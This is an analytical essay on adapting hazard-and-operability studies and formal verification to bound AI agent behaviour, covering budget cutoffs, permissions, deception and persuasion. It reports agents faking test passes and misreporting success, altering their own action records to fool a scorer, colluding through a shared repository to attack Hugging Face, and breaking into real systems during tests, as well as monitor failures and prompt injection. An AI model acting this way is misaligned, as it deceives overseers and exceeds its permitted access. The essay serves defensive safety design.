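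Speed and distance change gradually, and physics limits how fast, so an engineer can calculate how early to act. An email is either sent or not, so there is no gradual change to measure. The rule for reports sets a numerical limit of zero errors, but the first error already breaks it, which leaves no margin for acting early. SafeGate also has a setting for how severe a hazard must be before it blocks a command, but that setting is "high" on a scale that only ranks hazards.

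The factory robot's arm has the same problem as the email, since the monitor registers it only as folded or extended. Once the arm is extended at high speed, it is too late to intervene, so the monitor has to block the movement before it starts. A permission works the same way. Nobody has to calculate a response time, but the check must come before every action of that kind. If the invoice system can also send money without going through the check, the rule does not protect the company.

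### What a proof covers

A model checker's proof is stronger than an entry in a safeguards column because it shows that no sequence of events in the model leads to the forbidden state. Machin and colleagues let the robot's main software do anything physically possible in their model, so the proof still holds if the software is faulty or unpredictable. This is useful for AI because engineers can prove that the monitor will brake in time without understanding how a trained model chooses its route.

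Verification can also find conflicting rules. Masson describes a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible alone, but in heavy traffic the car cannot follow both. The airport robot's four strategies passed a check for this kind of conflict.

The proof holds only if the model's assumptions are true. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and that its interventions always work when the required conditions are met. On a real robot, engineers have to justify these assumptions with tests and backup equipment. Using a model in which closed valves never leak, engineers could have validly proved that the catalyst at the Torrance refinery would stay above the worn slide valve.

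A proof also does not cover rules that nobody listed. Obi and colleagues describe checking against written constraints as "structurally blind" to anything the engineer did not think of. A verifier might have proved that the temperature in the Louisville caramel reactor could never exceed the written limit, and the sugar would still have decomposed below that limit.

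## Whether deviation analysis could set bounds for AI behavior

A simple hypothetical case shows what guide words could contribute. A company uses an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to fix faults in its programs. The design intent is for the agent to correct one reported fault in an isolated copy of the code, for no more than $100, and to submit the change for a person to review. Its five tools let it read files, edit files, run tests, install approved packages and submit a change.

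### Seven guide words and one agent

A team could apply the guide words as follows, with the rows sorted by the kind of bound they suggest:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible bound | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No fix is possible with the listed tools | Stop and report after a set number of attempts | Number |
| More | The agent spends more than its budget | Cut off the spending | Number |
| Less | The agent runs too few tests | Require a minimum number of tests | Number |
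| As well as | The agent corrects the fault and also contacts an outside system | Allow connections only to the approved package server | Permission |
| Reverse | The change adds a fault | Keep the change out of the main code until a person approves it | Permission |
| Part of | The change corrects the fault in some cases but not in others | None evident | None |
| Other than | The agent makes the tests pass without correcting the fault, and reports success | None evident | None |

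The last two rows are the hardest. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a partial fix can pass every test. The company could rule out one way of faking a pass by stopping the agent from editing the test files, but the agent could still write code that gives the right answer only in the tests. The reviewer might notice, but a convincing report makes that less likely.

### Working out the spending cutoff

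The company can work out its spending cutoff in the same way as a tank's trip. Suppose a $100 loss is tolerable, the agent spends $2 a minute and stopping it takes 5 minutes. It can spend another $10 while it is stopping, so:

Cutoff = $100 − ($2 a minute × 5 minutes) = $90

Now suppose the agent can start copies of itself, and ten run at once. Together they spend $20 a minute, or $100 in the time it takes to stop them:

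| Agents running | Spending while they stop | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $90 |
| 3 | $30 | $70 |
| 10 | $100 | $0 |

With a cutoff of $0, the company could not safely let the ten agents start, so it has to limit the number of copies as well as the spending. A team could find this problem by applying "more" to the number of agents, much as a HAZOP team finds a second pump on a tank's inlet line. Splitting the budget would not help, because each copy would spend its whole $10 share while stopping. A faster shutdown would help, because if stopping took 30 seconds, ten copies would spend only $10 in that time and the cutoff would be $90 again.

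Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a team whose research system ran up a $47,000 bill in late 2025. Two of its four agents had fallen into a loop of asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Spending averaged about $3 a minute, and at that rate a $100 cutoff would have stopped the system in just over half an hour.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that caps its resources and time. When an agent hands work to others, their combined budgets must not exceed its own. This rule held in all 50 trials with three agents. One agent still used 56,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, against a limit of 40,000. The monitor could halt it only between actions, because a model's usage is unknown until a call finishes.

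A stricter meter could reserve the highest possible cost of each call before it starts. If no call can cost more than $2, the meter would block new calls once less than $2 of the budget was unreserved. The ten copies could then share one budget without overspending, as long as they all used the same meter.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that delegate work. Under its assumptions, the agents' total use stays within the original budget however often they retry, and software can check how the budget is divided before the first call. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses failures that can happen afterward, such as a duplicated message that releases the same money twice or a crash that leaves it unclear whether a purchase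 went through.

A limit may also reduce performance. When Ye and Tan gave pairs of agents 70 programming problems, contracts cut token use by 90 percent. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Real failures and the guide words that fit them

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favored whatever people would rate lowest. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

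A team that applied "reverse" to the reward would have had to ask what happens if the training favors bad text. It might still have dismissed the danger, because reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same error also reversed the penalty for straying from ordinary language, which kept the text fluent. A HAZOP team that considers one deviation at a time could miss this combination.

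The useful bound here would be a condition to meet before training starts. Someone could score one good text and one bad text and confirm that the good one earns the higher reward. The researchers suggested letting any rater stop the training, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Applying the guide word "as well as" to the test network would have led reviewers to ask what else a model could reach. "Other than" fits one case in which a model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. "Part of" fits the prompts because they did not specify which systems the exercise covered.

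*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The relevant guide word would again have been "as well as", because the repository carried messages as well as software.

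"No" may have been the most useful guide word in both cases. Many of the OpenAI agents were given tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, and the agents began looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had both no solution inside the permitted area and mixed signs about whether the setting was real. A team that applied "no" to the solution would have had to ask what an agent does when it cannot succeed.

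Choosing the right guide word is much easier after learning what happened. The same guide words would also have produced many deviations that never led to an incident. A team might also have written "no internet access" in the safeguards column and moved on. A fairer test would be to give the original designs to a team that had never heard of the incidents and see which deviations it took seriously.

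### Six premises

Even if a team asks these questions in time, the answers will lead to useful bounds only if several things are true:

1. Someone can state the intent precisely enough.
2. The system divides into parts with properties that people or software can observe.
3. People can trace causes and consequences without the physical laws that govern a plant.
4. Some measurable quantity marks where harm begins, as design pressure does for a vessel.
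5. The system does not work around the limit.
6. The study finds enough of the dangerous deviations to support the assurance that people draw from it.

### Stating the intent

Developers sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what such a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. The paper also says that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An intent such as "be a helpful assistant" is far too vague for a team to say where a deviation begins.

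Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, accept this objection and recommend agents built for a single task. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and has tools to list events, change them and send email. If a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent might move the meeting and then tell the user's colleagues what the appointment is for.

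Doshi and colleagues used STPA to find this hazard, but a HAZOP team could also find it by applying "as well as" to the contents of the email. Doshi and colleagues turned their analysis into two rules. An email must leave out anything private to people other than the recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. A computer can check both rules if it knows which details are private.

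Restricting an agent to one task gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model useful. A company could instead write a new intent for each task. Ye and Tan's contracts list the inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent with a contract for data analysis is not allowed to use a payment tool, even if it could reach one.

In the Anthropic tests, a list of permitted targets would have filled one obvious gap and might have changed what some models did. When researchers replayed parts of one incident and added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. So people can often state the intent of a narrow task well enough, though they probably can't do the same for a general assistant.

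### Dividing the system into parts

A fixed list of functions cannot cover every request, so *ARGOS* analyzes each instruction to a robot as it arrives. The software picks out the people, objects and actions in the instruction and looks up their physical properties in expert-written rules. A language model then assesses how those properties could combine to cause harm.

For a robot delivering hot soup near a playing child, the software combined the child's unpredictable movement with the soup's tendency to spill. An emergency stop could avoid a collision but still throw hot soup over the child, so the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake. *ARGOS* leaves the exact limits to later engineering, partly because language models tend to invent technical figures.

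The choice of property also affects which variable to limit. When a robot carried a rose near a balloon, an ordinary language model limited the robot's speed to 0.1 meters per second. A thorn can pop a balloon at any speed, so *ARGOS* limited the force of the robot's hand instead.

*ARGOS* produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three reviewers rated a sample of 108 scenarios from *ARGOS* and two simpler methods. They gave *ARGOS* an average of 7.3 out of 10 for uncovering unusual risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain language model. The ratings did not measure how many of the real hazards *ARGOS* found.

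Software agents pose another problem, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. Reading and publishing were both normal uses of its tools. Anything a model has read can affect what it does next, so the model does not divide neatly into nodes as a plant does.

A team can still use the tool calls as nodes, since other software can inspect and block each one. Doshi and colleagues propose labels that show whether data is private, whether its source is trustworthy and what each tool can do. A rule could then stop private data from reaching any tool that sends information outside the company. This works only if the labels are right. A flow meter measures flow directly, but whether a calendar entry is private depends on what it means and who will see it.

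### Tracing causes and consequences

Equations can predict how a tank fills, but no similar equation would have predicted the results from two Anthropic incidents. In one, a research model stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real, but it usually continued when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same record. A chemist who repeats a test under the same conditions expects nearly the same result. In the other incident, Anthropic looked for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause.

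People may not need to know what would cause a deviation in order to set a permission. They can see that publishing a customer's private file would do harm without knowing why an agent might publish it. They can then assume that the model may take any action its tools allow, and ask which combinations of actions must be impossible. SMOF treats a robot's main software in much the same way.

Doshi and colleagues tested this idea with Alloy, a program that searches a model of a system for ways to break a rule. It quickly found a way for private data to reach an outside email when the model had no restrictions. Once they added restrictions, Alloy found no violation in any sequence up to the length it searched, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The test used a simplified model with a fixed set of tools, not a working product.

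Repeated trials can help where nobody can trace the cause. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the same model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. A company could use such rates to decide whether an agent needs a stronger safeguard. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how well the rates predict behavior outside a test.

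### Finding where harm begins

Spending has no physical threshold like a vessel's rating, but the owner can set a limit by deciding how much money it can afford to lose. Society could similarly decide how much harm from AI it will tolerate, and developers could work backward from that to set limits on AI behavior.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Companies already publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger precautions, but these differ substantially between companies. Anterola and colleagues derive common thresholds from expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. For example, a model that raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one in a thousand would add $1 million a year in expected harm.

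It is hard to know how much a given ability changes that chance. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence, and for AI that automates AI research they base the threshold on the observed rate of progress instead of expected harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that some company thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. Such thresholds reflect a real concern but are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently.

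Other proposals have the same problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a "safe operating limit" for AI with five dimensions (capability, behavior, society, governance and ethics), whereas a pressure gauge measures only one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's capabilities and autonomy. Checking that rule would require a way to compare the strength of a safeguard with the capabilities of a model.

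Some quantities are easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can count those operations, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to what harm will follow.

#### Deception

Deception is harder to measure than spending because it depends on what the model "believes", if that word applies at all. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, but *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) cautions that the answer does not establish the model's internal belief.

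Another approach is to compare what a model says with its written reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) tested this on AI sellers in negotiations, using a monitor that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a seller's message hid or contradicted its reasoning. The monitor can miss strategic omissions and can flag a seller that is confused but not trying to deceive, so a count of its alarms would be an unreliable measure of deception.

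For the software agent, observable behavior may be a better guide. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) defines deception in software work by what a response does, without inferring intent. It counts deception as active when the response also shows awareness of the problem. It reports 92 percent agreement in labeling active deception and 96 percent for passive deception, so people can apply such definitions fairly consistently.

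A company could compare the agent's report with a record of the tests it ran. If the agent reports that 40 tests passed and the record shows 35, the claim is false, whatever the reason. This comparison covers only claims that the company can check. It would not catch an agent that truthfully reports 40 passes but omits a serious fault it noticed.

#### Persuasion

The evidence against a simple limit on persuasion is stronger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a hidden goal of changing or strengthening that opinion, or read a set of cards with arguments meant to do the same. Some versions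 of the model were given only the goal, while others were also told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. There was often no significant difference in how many minds the model changed with and without the instructions, which suggests that the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. A limit on the total number of techniques would therefore treat a tactic that seems to backfire the same as one that seems to work.

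The effect also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A limit based on American conversations about policy might be wrong for Indian conversations about health.

Developers could limit how much an AI system changes people's opinions, but a good argument also changes opinions. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes both manipulation and honest persuasion. Researchers can measure it in an experiment with a comparison group, but monitoring a single conversation cannot show what the person would have thought without it.

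### When the system works around the limit

Unlike a tank with a high-level switch, an AI agent might look for ways to defeat a safeguard that keeps it from completing a task. In the OpenAI incident, agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they reasoned that an automatic scorer would check those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they examined, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never people, but the altered records could also have misled a person who relied on them.

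Written instructions are also weak limits. Ye and Tan cite research showing that language models often exceed a tight stated budget. They use instructions to help an agent plan and a separate monitor to stop the agent. Doshi and colleagues also want software outside the agent to check each tool call before it runs. The company in the example should take the spending figure from the provider's meter, not from the agent's own estimate.

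A limit outside the model can still fail. In the Anthropic tests, someone had misconfigured the network isolation, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The OpenAI agents went through a service that was part of their normal environment, so checking only for forbidden connections might have missed the problem.

Before each run of the software agent, the company could try to reach an outside address from inside the isolated environment, and refuse to start the run if the attempt succeeds. It should also check what data can pass through the approved package server in each direction. A HAZOP team similarly asks whether fluid can flow backward through a permitted pipe.

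A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the evidence it uses. Anthropic tested a monitor that read models' reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in tests. A rule that forbids all outside connections applies even if the agent has a persuasive reason for making one.

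### How much the study has to find

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how to justify the safety of advanced AI, it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. HAZOP teams miss some dangers even in plants, where engineers have decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic did not anticipate its four incidents in pre-release testing, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.

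Even finding past incidents can be difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group containing the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A HAZOP team has to find problems before they happen, when there are no transcripts of them to search.

One answer is to forbid every action that is not on a list of permitted ones. If the company allows access only to the package server, it doesn't have to think of every dangerous website, as it would if it blocked them individually, because websites that nobody thought of are already off limits. The team then has to examine only the short list of permitted actions.

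This narrows the task but does not complete it, because permitted actions can still cause harm. The calendar agent revealed the medical appointment through an email tool it needed for its job. The company should therefore claim only what the study supports. With a tested meter, it could reasonably claim that the agent will not spend more than $100. To claim that the agent is safe, the company would need to have found every serious way the agent could do harm.

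### Which bounds the premises support

The premises hold much better for limits on resources and permissions than for limits on deception or persuasion:

| Premise | Spending and copies | Permissions | Deception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise intent | Holds | Holds for narrow tasks | Holds for false claims, less so for omissions | Doubtful, since honest arguments also change minds |
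| Observable parts | Holds | Holds for tool calls, if labels are right | Fails for beliefs, holds for some claims | Techniques are visible, effects mostly are not |
| Traceable causes and consequences | Holds | Holds for many consequences | Mostly fails | Fails across subjects and countries |
| Measurable start of harm | Holds, once the owner chooses a loss | Not needed for a yes-or-no rule | Fails | Fails |
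| No way around the limit | Holds if an outside meter sees all spending | Holds if the isolation works | Doubtful if the monitor relies on the model's words | Untested |
| Sufficient coverage | Holds for a narrow claim | Holds for a narrow claim | Fails | Fails |

Spending usually builds up gradually enough to leave a margin, but one deleted file can do all its harm at once.

Where the premises fail for what an agent says, the company can still limit the effects of its statements. For example, it could run the tests itself and keep the change out of the main code unless they pass. The agent could still lie about the tests, but the lie alone would not get the change accepted. A bank could keep a customer service agent from discussing investments, the subject on which the model in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments was most persuasive. A general-purpose assistant has no such obvious limit,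 because people ask it for advice on almost anything.
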